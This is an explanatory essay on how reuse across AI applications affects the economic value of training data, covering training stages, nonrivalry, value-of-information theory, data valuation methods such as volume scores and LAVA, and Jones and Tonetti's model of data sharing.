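# How reuse across AI applications affects the economic value of training data, and how that value is estimated

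## What it means to put a value on training data

Training data is the text, images, recordings, worked examples and practice tasks from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Developers collect much of it from the public web, license some from publishers and archives, and pay people or run other models to produce the rest. A chip can work on only one job at a time, and electricity is gone after use, but training does not use up a dataset, and anyone with a copy can reuse it for another model at almost no extra cost. Its value therefore depends heavily on who is using it, for what purpose, and what data they and their competitors already have. Economists, accountants and computer scientists have all proposed ways to estimate this value, but Coyle and Manley (2022), in *What is the Value of Data?*, a review for the Bennett Institute at Cambridge, found no consensus among them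 on a method.

### What a model learns from, stage by stage

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the model's output closer to a target. Developers usually train a model in three stages, and what counts as data differs at each stage.

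Pretraining uses far more data than any other stage of training. The developer splits text into tokens, fragments roughly the size of a short word, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the text needs no labels. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, a step it calls midtraining. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

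Fine-tuning turns the base model into something people can use by training it on examples of a job done well, such as a question with a good answer or the full record of an agent working through a task. A variant called preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA lists among its fine-tuning data about 370,000 conversations in which a model operates a computer through its command line, and about 135,000 safety examples, 45,000 in English and the rest translated into six other languages. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. For SmolLM3, another open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 11.2 trillion tokens up to the end of midtraining and 37.5 billion afterwards, a ratio of about 300 to one.

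In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a grader (usually automatic) scores the attempt, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. The data here is an RL environment with its tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the set of actions the model can take plus the simulated surroundings those actions affect. A task is a prompt plus a grader. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of a spreadsheet program, the task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw figures, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A single environment can have hundreds of tasks. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a smaller model, on 21 environments and 37 RL datasets.

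One dataset can end up in many products by several routes, the simplest of which is that developers build many models from one base model. The Olmo team turned the same base into a model that reasons at length before answering, another that gives short direct replies, and a set of research models trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. All of them inherit what the base learned from its pretraining text.

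Developers also reuse data by copying it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, which a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Soofi S is a foundation model, meaning a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many applications. Most of its text came from collections that NVIDIA had released and used for its own Nemotron models, and some came from the Allen Institute's Olmo data. RL environments are reused in a third way, because the same environment can let a model practice, test a model, or generate successful attempts for fine-tuning.

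### Four things that "value" can mean

The value of a dataset can mean any of four things. Production cost is the cost of gathering, cleaning and labelling the data, or of producing the same data again (its replacement cost). Price is what a buyer paid for access, which can be nothing. Benefit to one user is what a particular organisation gains from having the data, such as revenue, savings or a more accurate model. Benefit to everyone is the total gain to all users, including people who never see the data but rely on products made with it, minus harms such as lost privacy.

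The Protein Data Bank shows how much a dataset's cost and price can differ. It is a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, which laboratories determined by experiment over decades. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, count more than 230,000 structures. Reproducing them would cost around $19 billion, according to *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, while running the archive costs about $5 million a year, according to *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments*. Anyone may download the whole archive for free.

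Google DeepMind, for example, trained its AlphaFold programs on the archive to predict the shape of a protein. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* notes that Isomorphic Labs, a sister company under Alphabet, will use the latest version for its own drug design, so part of the archive's value will reach one firm as private profit. *The economic impact of open science* reports an estimate of the value to everyone of $2.5 billion a year. This is a yearly flow, so it can't be compared directly with a one-off cost of $19 billion. The estimate counts only the working time that researchers save, which the analysts inferred from website traffic and an earlier study of a different institute, so it excludes the value of any medicine that comes out of AlphaFold.

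### Nonrival and excludable

The gap between price and benefit has a lot to do with two properties that economists use to classify goods. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, and nonrival if it does not. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Bread is both rival and excludable, while sunlight is neither.

Data is nonrival, and only partly excludable. The model Soofi S was trained on both open and restricted data. The consortium could copy the NVIDIA collections without depriving NVIDIA of them, and NVIDIA had chosen not to exclude anyone. The same training run also used Genios, a commercial archive of 193 million German newspaper and trade-press articles. That text is just as nonrival, but its licence bars the consortium from passing it on, so Droste and colleagues publish only aggregate statistics about it. Genios made up 1.3% of the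 tokens in the first and largest phase of training.

A licence can prevent people from using data even when the file is public. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA kept about 21,700 of the more than 97,000 recorded research sessions in an open collection, dropping those whose sources had not been cleared for commercial use. Such exclusion is imperfect, though. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that buyers cannot judge the quality of data without examining it, and examining it makes copying possible.

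Data is distinct from the right to use it. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026) observes that an exclusive licence is rival, because only one party can hold it, even though the data itself is not. A seller who grants a second licence doesn't change the first buyer's files but may make them less valuable.

Nonrivalry also means that charging for data loses benefits in a way that charging for bread does not. *Valuing geospatial information* (2015), a survey of people who download images from Landsat, the US government's Earth-observation satellites, put the mean value of one image at $912 for established American users and $367 for new users and those who returned once the images became free. A $100 charge is well below either figure, but it would still destroy about $37.5 million of benefit a year, because people who value an image at less than $100 would go without, and turning them away would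 save the government almost nothing. The amounts are uncertain because they come from survey answers rather than purchases, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

### What one more dataset adds

The average contribution of a dataset is the total gain divided by the amount of data. The marginal contribution is the gain from adding one more piece to the existing data. The two differ when returns diminish, as they usually do for language models. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas summarise scaling research as finding that performance grows as a power of dataset size, with an exponent typically between 0.3 and 0.5.

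Suppose a model's score grows as the amount of data raised to the power 0.4, and the data comes in ten equal batches. If the first batch gives a score of 1, all ten together give 10 to the power 0.4, or about 2.51. The average contribution is 0.25 per batch, but the tenth batch adds only 0.10. On a curve of this shape, the marginal contribution is roughly the exponent times the average, whatever the size of the dataset. Paying every supplier the marginal contribution of the last batch would therefore distribute about 1.04 of the total 2.51. To divide up the rest, researchers might use the Shapley value, which averages a dataset's marginal contribution over every order in which the datasets could arrive. The curve measures model performance, not money, and there is little evidence about its shape beyond about 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of public text on the internet.

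A smooth curve also doesn't show how much the value of data depends on the application and on the data a user already has. In one experiment, NVIDIA took a smaller model that had already seen 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with new legal datasets in the mix. Its average accuracy on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. In another, NVIDIA added synthetic questions and answers on many subjects. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, but accuracy in mathematics only rose from 87.6 to 87.9, so the value of the added data depended on what the model was for. The large gains probably overstate the data's value somewhat, since NVIDIA modelled some of the legal questions on LegalBench tasks and generated the synthetic ones from the training portions of public benchmarks.

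The value of a dataset depends on what data its user already holds, because datasets interact. Two datasets are complements if they are worth more together than separately, and substitutes if they are worth less. Credit records are the standard example of complements. Coyle and Manley describe how lenders give their records to a credit bureau and then buy back scores based on everyone's records, which makes sense only if the pool is worth more than its parts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a measurement by Schaefer and Sapi in which an extra observation became more valuable to a search engine as its stock of data grew. The survey treats this as a general property of data, which is hard to reconcile with the diminishing returns in language modelling. A more cautious reading is that more text of the same kind mostly substitutes for existing text, while records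 that fill in each other's gaps are complements, and that only a test can show which case applies.

Computing power can substitute for data, which is easiest to see where data is scarce. There is much less good German web text than English, so the Soofi team ran its best pool of German pages through pretraining 8.4 times and filled out the rest with machine translations from English. Translating uses computing power in place of collecting new text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think this substitution is limited, because synthetic data cannot fully replace real data on unusual cases and new domains, and nobody has measured well how much computing power replaces a given amount of data. In other respects, computing power and data are complements. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each RL task, most of which is wasted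 if the task is bad.

### The units in which data changes hands

Pricing training data requires a unit, and the field has not settled on one. AI researchers count tokens, economists discuss datasets, and privacy law deals with the records of individual people. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose a hierarchy of five units, each usually traded in its own way.

| Unit | What it is | How it usually changes hands |
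|---|---|---|
| Token | The smallest fragment a model processes | Indirectly, through metered access to a model |
| Record | One observation or labelled example | In bulk, through labelling platforms |
| Dataset | A curated collection of records | Under licence |
| Corpus | Many datasets together | As a collection for pretraining |
| Stream | A continuous feed over time | By subscription or paid access |

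Values do not simply add up from one level to the next. Checking a single record costs too much to be worthwhile, so records sell in bulk, and a corpus is valuable for its variety and coverage, which no single record has. RL environments don't fit neatly into these levels. They are software with tasks attached, and Barber and Denain found that people in the trade disagree about where an environment ends and a task begins.

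A dataset's value can change as more models, applications and organisations use it, and estimates of that value differ in which uses they count. Because data is nonrival, reuse can add value, an effect economists have built into formal models of growth, but leakage, ageing and competitors with the same data can reduce it. A production cost, a licence fee or a benchmark gain can be accurate and still cover only one use of the data, or none. Coyle and Manley argue that the common cost-based, income-based and market-based methods all leave out the wider value that comes from nonrivalry, so even a genuine market price only partly measures what the data is worth to society.

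## Does a dataset have a value apart from its use?

If a dataset had a value of its own, a valuer could measure it once and use that figure for every model and application that reuses the data. Replacement cost is the same for every user, but a given user may have no reason to pay it. It is harder to establish whether any of the benefit is also the same for every user. According to decision theory, it mostly is not, with one important exception. Computer scientists have tried to avoid this problem by calculating scores largely from the data itself.

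### The value of information

Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a decision. They take the expected payoff of the best choice someone can make with the information, and subtract the expected payoff of the best choice without it:

V = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown fact, s is a signal about it, a is an action and u is the payoff. In the first term the user chooses after seeing the signal, and in the second the user chooses without it. Ronald Howard developed this idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

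Suppose half of a lender's applicants will repay and half won't. The lender gains 10 on a loan that is repaid and loses 10 on one that isn't. It can buy a credit score that is right 80% of the time for both groups. Without the score, lending to everybody earns 0 on average, the same as lending to nobody. With it, the lender approves the half of applicants who score well. Four in five of them repay, so an approved loan earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. Since half of applicants are approved, the score is worth 3 per applicant.

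A second lender gains 40 on a good loan and still loses only 10 on a bad one. Lending to everybody already earns it 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15. Among applicants with a bad score, one in five still repays, and 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so the lender does no better by refusing them. The same score, with the same accuracy, is worth 0. (For any gain G between 10 and 40, the value is 4 − 0.1 × G.)

A dataset's value depends on the data its user already has as well as on the user's payoffs. Suppose each lender gets a second score that is as accurate as the first and has independent errors. It adds nothing for the first lender, because an applicant with one good and one bad score is an even bet again, and approving only those with two good scores still earns 3 per applicant. The second lender had no use for the first score alone, but the pair is worth 2.4 to it, because two bad scores are strong enough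 evidence to refuse a loan.

Howard found a similar interaction in a contract-bidding problem. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that profit, and learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, but learning both would add 29/96, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range of the cost, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can use it to bid just below its rivals, or to stay out when the contract would lose money.

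Howard rejected Claude Shannon's information theory as a measure of value because it measures the information in a message by how improbable the message was, whatever it is about. In Howard's example, if losing all your assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information.

The value of information is also an average over possible outcomes, calculated before the information is known. In a follow-up paper, Howard calculated that learning the cost in the bidding problem had a 7 in 32 chance of lowering the company's profit, even though it raises profit on average. The formula is harder to apply when users differ in their attitude to risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against measuring value by the gain in expected utility when risk attitude is important, which rules out the most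 obvious common scale.

A bigger practical problem is that the formula requires a list of decisions with their probabilities and payoffs. A lender can write such a list, but a company that collects text for pretraining can't, because most of the applications don't exist yet. This is probably the best reason to want a measure of value that doesn't depend on use.

### When one source is better for everybody

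Some comparisons don't depend on the payoffs. A score that is right 80% of the time is at least as good for a lender as one that is right 70% of the time, whatever the lender's profits are. The lender could turn the better score into the worse one by flipping one report in six at random, and adding random errors never helps anyone decide.

The statistician David Blackwell characterised when one source of information is more informative than another in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), and extended the result to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a version in which every decision maker who updates beliefs correctly can expect to do at least as well with source A as with source B if and only if someone could generate B from A by adding randomness. Whether B can be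 generated this way doesn't depend on payoffs, so if it can, A is at least as good as B for every possible use.

This is the strongest case for intrinsic value, and it covers some real comparisons. A dataset ranks at least as high as any part of itself, and at least as high as a copy in which someone has scrambled some labels at random. (The theorem ignores the cost of processing the data, so it doesn't follow that a developer should always train on the larger set.)

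Most pairs of datasets aren't related in this way, though. Suppose the lenders can also buy a fraud list that includes half of the bad borrowers and no good ones. Both lenders lose 10 on a bad loan. The table shows the value of each source per applicant.

| What the lender knows | Lender who gains 10 on a good loan | Lender who gains 40 on a good loan |
|---|---|---|
| One score, right 80% of the time | 3 | 0 |
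| Two such scores, with independent errors | 3 | 2.4 |
| The fraud list | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Exactly who will repay | 5 | 5 |

The first lender prefers the score and the second prefers the list, so neither source can be better for everybody. Adding noise to one source can't reproduce the other, because only the list never names a good borrower and only the score catches 80% of the bad ones. Shannon's measure ranks the list higher, at about 0.31 bits against 0.28 for the score, which is the wrong order for the first lender.

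Narrowing the range of uses sometimes allows more comparisons between datasets. Blackwell introduced weaker rankings that cover only problems with a limited number of possible choices. When the unknown has just two states, as with good and bad borrowers, these rankings coincide with the full ranking, so considering only yes-or-no lending decisions would not make more datasets comparable. *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) allows more comparisons by restricting preferences instead. It gives conditions under which a source with two possible signals beats another for a class of problems that includes monotone ones, roughly those where better news always calls for a higher action, such as a larger loan. Such a ranking is useful, but it applies only to a type of use.

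Even where Blackwell's ranking holds, it doesn't account for the information a user already has. If the second lender owns the 80% score, another copy is worth nothing to it. An independent score that is right only 70% of the time is worth 1.6 per applicant, so the lower-ranked source is the better purchase. The ranking also doesn't measure how much a source is worth. The 80% score ranks above the 70% score for every user, yet each on its own is worth 0 to this lender.

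Finally, the ranking always depends on what someone is trying to learn. Randomly scrambled repayment records are worse than clean ones for learning who repays. But a researcher who studies how clerks make mistakes needs the records with the clerks' real mistakes, and a corrected copy is useless for that purpose.

### Scores that need no task

Computer scientists usually value training data by its effect on a model. Data Shapley, for instance, gives each record its Shapley value, using the model's accuracy as the score. That requires a learning algorithm and a validation set of separate examples for testing the model. Sellers may disagree about which validation set to use, and *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* shows that the choice can change the records' values significantly. Several groups have tried to value data without a learning algorithm, a validation set,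 or both.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, use the diversity of the records. They put the data in a table X with one row per record and one column per feature, such as the age and mileage of a used car, and compute

Vol(X) = √det(XᵀX)

With two records and two features, the volume is the area of the parallelogram that the records span. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1, while (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are nearly the same and span only 0.1. For linear regression with a single feature, Xu and colleagues prove that, of two parts of a dataset, the one with the larger volume always predicts the whole better. With more features, this is only a tendency. In their simulations with up to ten features, the dataset with the larger volume had the lower prediction error more than half the time.

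Plain volume is also easy to inflate. Copying every record once multiplies it by 2 to the power of half the number of features, so a dataset with eight features would look 16 times as valuable. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the feature space into small cubes, replace the records in each cube with their average, and limit how much repeats can add. With one choice of settings, copying can raise this "robust volume" by at most about 10%.

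In one test, Xu and colleagues valued used-car data against validation sets from different manufacturers. Leave-one-out values (the loss in performance when one dataset is removed) changed a lot with the validation set, while the volume-based values stayed the same. Xu and colleagues count this stability as an advantage, and it is one for sellers who have to agree on how to divide a payment. But a Ford dealer has good reason to value Ford records more than an Audi dealer does, and a score that is the same for both leaves out that difference.

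Volume can be computed without a buyer or a test, but it still depends on choices and assumptions. Someone has to choose the features, which come from a neural network in the experiments with text and house prices. Putting the features on a common scale assumes that they follow a bell curve, which makes unusual records count for more. Labels don't affect volume, so scrambling every price in a used-car dataset would leave it unchanged. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, cites earlier work in which this was often the main reason for poor results. *Data Reliability Scoring* (2025) does use labels, applying a similar determinant to the distribution of observations under each reported label to measure how reliable the labels are.

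Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar (2022), in *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation*, object that volume gives a dataset the same value for every buyer. A hospital that wants chest X-rays would have to rate a varied collection of animal pictures highly. A seller could also raise the score by adding random noise. Their method compares the seller's data with data the buyer already has. The buyer finds the main directions in which its own data varies and sends those directions to the seller, who reports how much the seller's data varies along each. A broker then computes two scores between 0 and 1:

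relevance = geometric mean of (smaller variance ÷ larger variance)

diversity = geometric mean of (difference in variance ÷ larger variance)

In one example, the buyer's variances are 1.01 and 0.23 and the seller's are 0.53 and 0.47, which gives a relevance of about 0.51 and a diversity of about 0.49. Relevance and diversity never add up to more than 1. The buyer hides its variances from the seller, so the seller doesn't know what to fake. Adding noise raises diversity but lowers relevance.

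Amiri and colleagues' method is task-agnostic only in the sense that nobody names a task, since the buyer's data stands in for one. The buyer also has to decide how much diversity to trade for relevance. Amiri and colleagues note that this depends on how much data the buyer has, because a buyer with few records may not be able to learn from very different ones. Their main experiments check that the scores match intuition (handwritten digits the buyer lacks score as more diverse, and pure noise as nearly irrelevant), but don't test whether a model improves. Because the diversity formula is a product, a seller whose data matches the buyer's exactly in one direction scores zero for diversity, however different the data is in other directions.

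LAVA drops the learning algorithm but keeps the validation set. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, measure how far the training data is from the validation data with a Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to rearrange one collection of points into the other. The cost of moving one example onto another combines the distance between their features with a distance between their labels, where two labels are far apart if the examples that carry them look different. For models whose output doesn't jump when the input changes slightly, Just and colleagues prove that

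validation error ≤ training error + constant × distance + a remainder

The remainder is small if similar inputs mostly have the same label in both collections. A record then gets a high value if giving it more weight would shrink the distance. The software that computes the distance produces these values as a by-product, so nobody has to retrain a model for each record.

LAVA is good at finding bad data. Just and colleagues added strong noise to 12,500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and LAVA ranked all of them among the 15,000 lowest-valued images. It did less well when the mistakes were more plausible. When they hid deer among the trucks, 94% of the first 500 images LAVA picked out were deer, but when they hid cats among the dogs, only about 46% were cats. The tests used 10,000 validation images, and the team first trained a neural network on those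 images to extract features, so the method still involves some modelling choices. They list the dependence on validation data as a limitation, because buyers and sellers may not have a suitable set when they trade.

*Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set* replaces the outside test with cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of the data and is tested on the rest. Judging a dataset against itself would presumably favour records that resemble the others, whatever the data is later used for. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) describes robust volume, LAVA and similar methods as different valuation rules or proxies. That seems right, because they estimate usefulness with little computation by relying on stated assumptions instead of a specific task.

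### Fitness for a purpose

Part of the disagreement is about what "intrinsic" means. Amiri and colleagues call their method "intrinsic" because it is based on the data and not on supply and demand, yet its results differ for every buyer. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas deny that data has intrinsic value in the stronger sense of a value that belongs to the data regardless of who has it. They hold that its value depends on what other data exists, how someone will use it, and who can get access to it.

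The lenders show how a dataset's value depends on its use and on other data. The effect of who else has access to the data is harder to fit into Howard's formula, which assumes one decision maker in a world that doesn't react. Knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27/96 only if the rivals don't find out and change their bids. A user can include such reactions in the payoffs, but the value then depends on who else has the data, which is also why some buyers pay a premium for exclusivity.

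Philosophers have reached a similar view about data quality, which many people would expect to be intrinsic even if value isn't. Information is commonly defined as high-quality if it is fit for its purpose. But, as Phyllis Illari points out, people also expect some aspects of quality, such as accuracy, to hold whatever the purpose, and they hesitate to call information high-quality if it suits only one purpose. Illari's solution is to treat quality as a relation between information and its uses, so that each aspect of quality matters for particular uses. In an emergency, for example, a health agency may prefer prompt figures to complete ones.

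Evidence from medicine supports this. Jacob Stegenga found that ratings of the same clinical study differ depending on which checklist is used and who applies it. Evidence-based medicine usually ranks randomised trials highest, but Saana Jukola argues that such trials are often impossible in nutrition research for practical and ethical reasons, so using the same ranking there would undervalue the best evidence available.

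People who want to reuse a dataset need a quality rating before they know exactly how it will perform. Such ratings are useful, but they reflect the priorities of whoever made them. A photo collection that its makers checked carefully for correct object names may be poor for training a model to judge distances.

Datasets still differ in quality. Random errors make data worse for every question about the thing it records, as Blackwell's theorem explains. But if a dataset's value depends on its use, no single number can express that value. Coyle and Manley's review similarly matches valuation methods to types of data and purposes instead of picking one method for everything.

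### Model weights, benchmarks and RL environments

The same reasoning applies to other things developers reuse, such as model weights. Weights aren't quite information in Howard's sense, because a user can run a model without learning anything from them, but their value to that user is still the payoff with the model minus the payoff with the next best option. If a better model becomes available for free, the older weights may suddenly lose most of their value to a firm, even though they haven't changed. The case for general value is stronger for a broad base model than for most datasets because it has so many uses, but this only means that its value is positive for many users, and the amount still differs for each. Even ranking models by value is difficult, because a larger model that gives better answers usually costs more to run, and some users will prefer the cheaper one.

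Benchmarks fit the formula more closely because they provide information about models. A score on a legal test is worth something to a law firm only if it changes which model the firm chooses, so the test is worth nothing to the firm if all the candidates score the same. Access also matters more for benchmarks than for most data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas include benchmark leakage among the effects that make data rival in practice. When test questions end up in one developer's training data, other people learn less from that developer's score.

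The value of an RL environment depends on how good the model already is. If a grader marks each attempt only as right or wrong, a model that solves every task or fails every task gets the same mark each time, and the marks don't distinguish better strategies from worse ones. The same environment can therefore be useful to a developer with a middling model and useless to developers whose models are too weak or too strong. It may become valuable to a developer with a weak model once that model begins to solve some of the tasks.

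## How reuse across applications adds value

Since a dataset is worth something different to each user, its total value has to be a sum over users. The producer pays for the data once, and each further use adds its own benefit:

Net value = Σᵢ (Bᵢ − Aᵢ) − C

Bᵢ is the benefit of the dataset to user i, given the data that user already has. Aᵢ is the cost of adapting the dataset to that use, and C is the one-time cost of producing it.

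Suppose a dataset costs 100 to produce, and each use is worth 50 and costs 5 to adapt the data. With one use, the dataset loses 55 (50 − 5 − 100). With two it loses 10, and with three it gains 35. If data were rival, like steel, each user would need a new batch costing 100, and three uses would lose 165. Reuse adds less value when a user already has similar data. If the third user gains only 12 from the dataset for this reason, the three uses together lose 3.

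Once the data exists, C is already spent, so any further use that is worth more than its adaptation cost adds value, however small the use is. Before the data exists, the producer has to ask who will pay. A producer who gains 45 from its own use will not spend 100 unless it can sell to the other two users. Any price between 27.50 and 45 would leave all three better off. (The formula assumes that one user's benefit doesn't fall when another gets the data, which may not hold if they compete.)

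### Jones and Tonetti's model

Economists have studied what happens when such sales don't take place. The best-known model is Jones and Tonetti's, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). The figures below come from their 2019 working paper.

They start by separating data from ideas, which are also nonrival. An idea is a set of instructions for making something, such as the software that drives a car. Data is an input that helps to produce or improve the instructions, such as recordings of people driving. In the model, each firm makes its own variety of a product, and its output Y depends on its labour L and on the data D it can use:

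Y = D^η × L

The exponent η (eta) measures how strongly output responds to data, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06. A firm that doubles its staff and lets everyone use the same data doubles its output. If it also doubles its data, output rises by a factor of 2^1.06, or about 2.085. Economists call this increasing returns. With a rival input such as machinery, a firm normally has to double both the staff and the machines to double output.

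The data comes from customers. Every unit sold produces one unit of data, as every mile in a Tesla produces a recording that can improve later driving. A firm can learn from its own customers and from those of other firms:

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here x is the share of its own data that the firm uses, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it can use, N is the number of firms, and α is the weight on the firm's own data, which Jones and Tonetti set at one half. Suppose there are 100 firms of equal size. If none shares data, the bracket is 0.5. If each firm makes half its data available to the others, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25.5, so every firm has 51 times as much data as before. At η = 0.06, this raises output by about 27%. Higher output also produces more data, which raises output again, for a total gain of about 29%.

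A larger economy has more firms, but each firm learns from more customers as the economy grows only if firms share data. Otherwise it learns just from its own customers, however large the economy is. Jones and Tonetti calculate that with population growth of 2% a year, income per person grows by 0.79% a year with sharing and 0.67% without.

This extra growth comes from firms using each other's data rather than from the nonrivalry of ideas. In an appendix, Jones and Tonetti rewrite production as if ideas were rival, with constant returns to data and labour together, so that only data is nonrival, and the growth rate stays the same.

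### Why firms hoard data, and what it costs

A firm that owns its customers' data uses all of it, because the loss of privacy falls on the customers. It can also sell the data to other firms, but this makes the firm easier for rivals to replace. In the model, the yearly chance of being replaced is 0.2 × x̃², where x̃ is the share of the data sold. Selling all of it would make the chance 20%, which gives the firm an expected life of five years. Selling 49% makes the chance 4.8%, and selling 13% makes it 0.3%.

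Firms in the main example choose 13%. The loss they are avoiding falls mostly on their own shareholders, not on society, because when a rival takes over a product, the product continues and the rival's shareholders gain. So firms turn down sales that would benefit everyone else by more than the buyers could pay.

How much they should share depends on the value people place on privacy. Jones and Tonetti assume that having all your data used by every firm is as bad as losing 10% of your consumption. The best share then works out as

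x̃ = √(η ÷ (1 − η) ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.56

When consumers own the data, they sell 49% of it. This is a little too low because firms with market power pay less for data than it is worth to society. When firms own the data, the share they sell depends on their risk of being replaced, not on the privacy cost. If that risk were a tenth as large, firms would sell about 40% of their data.

| Who controls the data | Share that other firms use | Consumption per person | Growth per year | Welfare, compared with the best outcome |
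|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 45.3 | 0.79% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 44.7 | 0.79% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 40.7 | 0.79% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 22.4 | 0.67% | 39.6% |

A welfare figure of 92.5% means that people are as well off as they would be under the best outcome with 7.5% less consumption. The figures count privacy as a benefit. Consumers gain extra privacy worth about 3% of consumption because firms are reluctant to sell data, but they lose more than that from worse products. The American Economic Association's (2020) summary of the published version reports a similar degree of hoarding, with firms selling their competitors about a quarter as much data as consumers would.

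Jones and Tonetti present these numbers as an example, not a formal calibration to the US economy. They derive η from a guess that data accounts for no more than 5% of GDP. They also look at image recognition, where each doubling of the number of training images reduces errors by 5% to 6% on average. That supports the shape of the curve, but nobody knows how fewer errors translate into productivity. The ranking of the owners is fairly robust. Across a wide range of values for privacy costs, the risk of replacement and η, consumer ownership was usually better than firm ownership, and in the worst case it was 0.7% worse.

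The figure for a ban on sales is much less robust. Jones and Tonetti's parameters imply an economy of about 100,000 firms, where each firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. A firm in the best outcome therefore has about 56,000 times as much data as a firm under the ban. Raising 56,000 to the power η ÷ (1 − η), about 0.064, gives about 2, which is almost exactly the ratio of 45.3 to 22.4 in the table. So nearly all of the lost consumption comes from extending a power law over a very long range. If only ten firms had data useful to each other, the same formula would give a gain from sharing of about 12%. Jones and Tonetti say the model may fit a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. For an industry, the smaller gain seems to me a more plausible reading of their equations.

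### Objections to the model

The value of reuse depends on how useful one firm's data is to another. The CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, argues that Jones and Tonetti treat data as general-purpose when most of it is specific to the firm that collected it. It cites interviews by Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg, who asked engineers and executives how they would use data exported from Facebook to build a competitor. The interviewees found the data too limited to reproduce Facebook and too specific to it to be much use for anything else. Another example is the loyalty programme of the casino company Caesars. Assessors valued it at nearly $1 billion in bankruptcy proceedings, but an official report warned that a buyer would struggle to merge it into its own programme.

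In the reuse formula, these are cases where B is small or A is large for everybody except the original owner. Jones and Tonetti themselves cite a study of Amazon by Bajari and colleagues with a similar finding. Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved as it gathered more weeks of data on that product, but having more products in the same category hardly helped.

If outside data is useless, the term for outside data becomes zero and the firm still learns from its own customers, as it does under a ban on data sales. The CGO therefore goes too far in claiming that the equations become undefined in this case. In an appendix variant that multiplies own and outside data, a firm with no outside data could produce nothing, but the results don't use that variant.

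In a law review article, Stern (2024) raises the more basic objection that the claim that information is nonrival rests either on unproven assumptions about what people want or on a judgement about which reasons for restricting use should count. If I don't want strangers to have my medical records, a stranger who reads them makes me worse off, even though my copy is intact. Jones and Tonetti say that data is infinitely usable "at a technological level", and they count the loss of privacy as a separate harm. This answers part of the objection, but they assume the size of that harm, and their choice to weigh it against consumption is the kind of judgement Stern describes.

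Two further assumptions affect the case for consumer ownership. The first is that consumers can't promise to sell to only one firm. If they could, a firm that feared competition would pay them for exclusive access, and the result would look like firm ownership. The second is that data is a free by-product of sales, so C is zero. But someone has to pay for expert-written examples and RL environments, and a rule that spreads data widely could leave nobody willing to pay. Jones and Tonetti, in slides from 2020, list a weaker incentive to collect data among the possible drawbacks of forced sharing.

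### Two kinds of economies of scope

In this model, sharing lets many firms use the same data and lets each firm combine data from many sources. Economists call both effects economies of scope, which causes some confusion.

Economies of scope from reuse are cost savings. If two firms each spend 100 to produce the same dataset, they spend 200 in total, while one dataset that serves both costs 100 plus the cost of adapting it. Reuse can be worthwhile even if the data doesn't improve.

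*Economies Of Scope In Data Aggregation*, by Hocuk, Martens and colleagues, defines economies of scope in aggregation as the gain in predictive power from adding complementary variables to a dataset. Variables are facts about each case, such as a patient's age, income and blood pressure, so adding variables is different from adding more patients. The second lender's two credit scores are a small example, because they are useless separately but valuable together.

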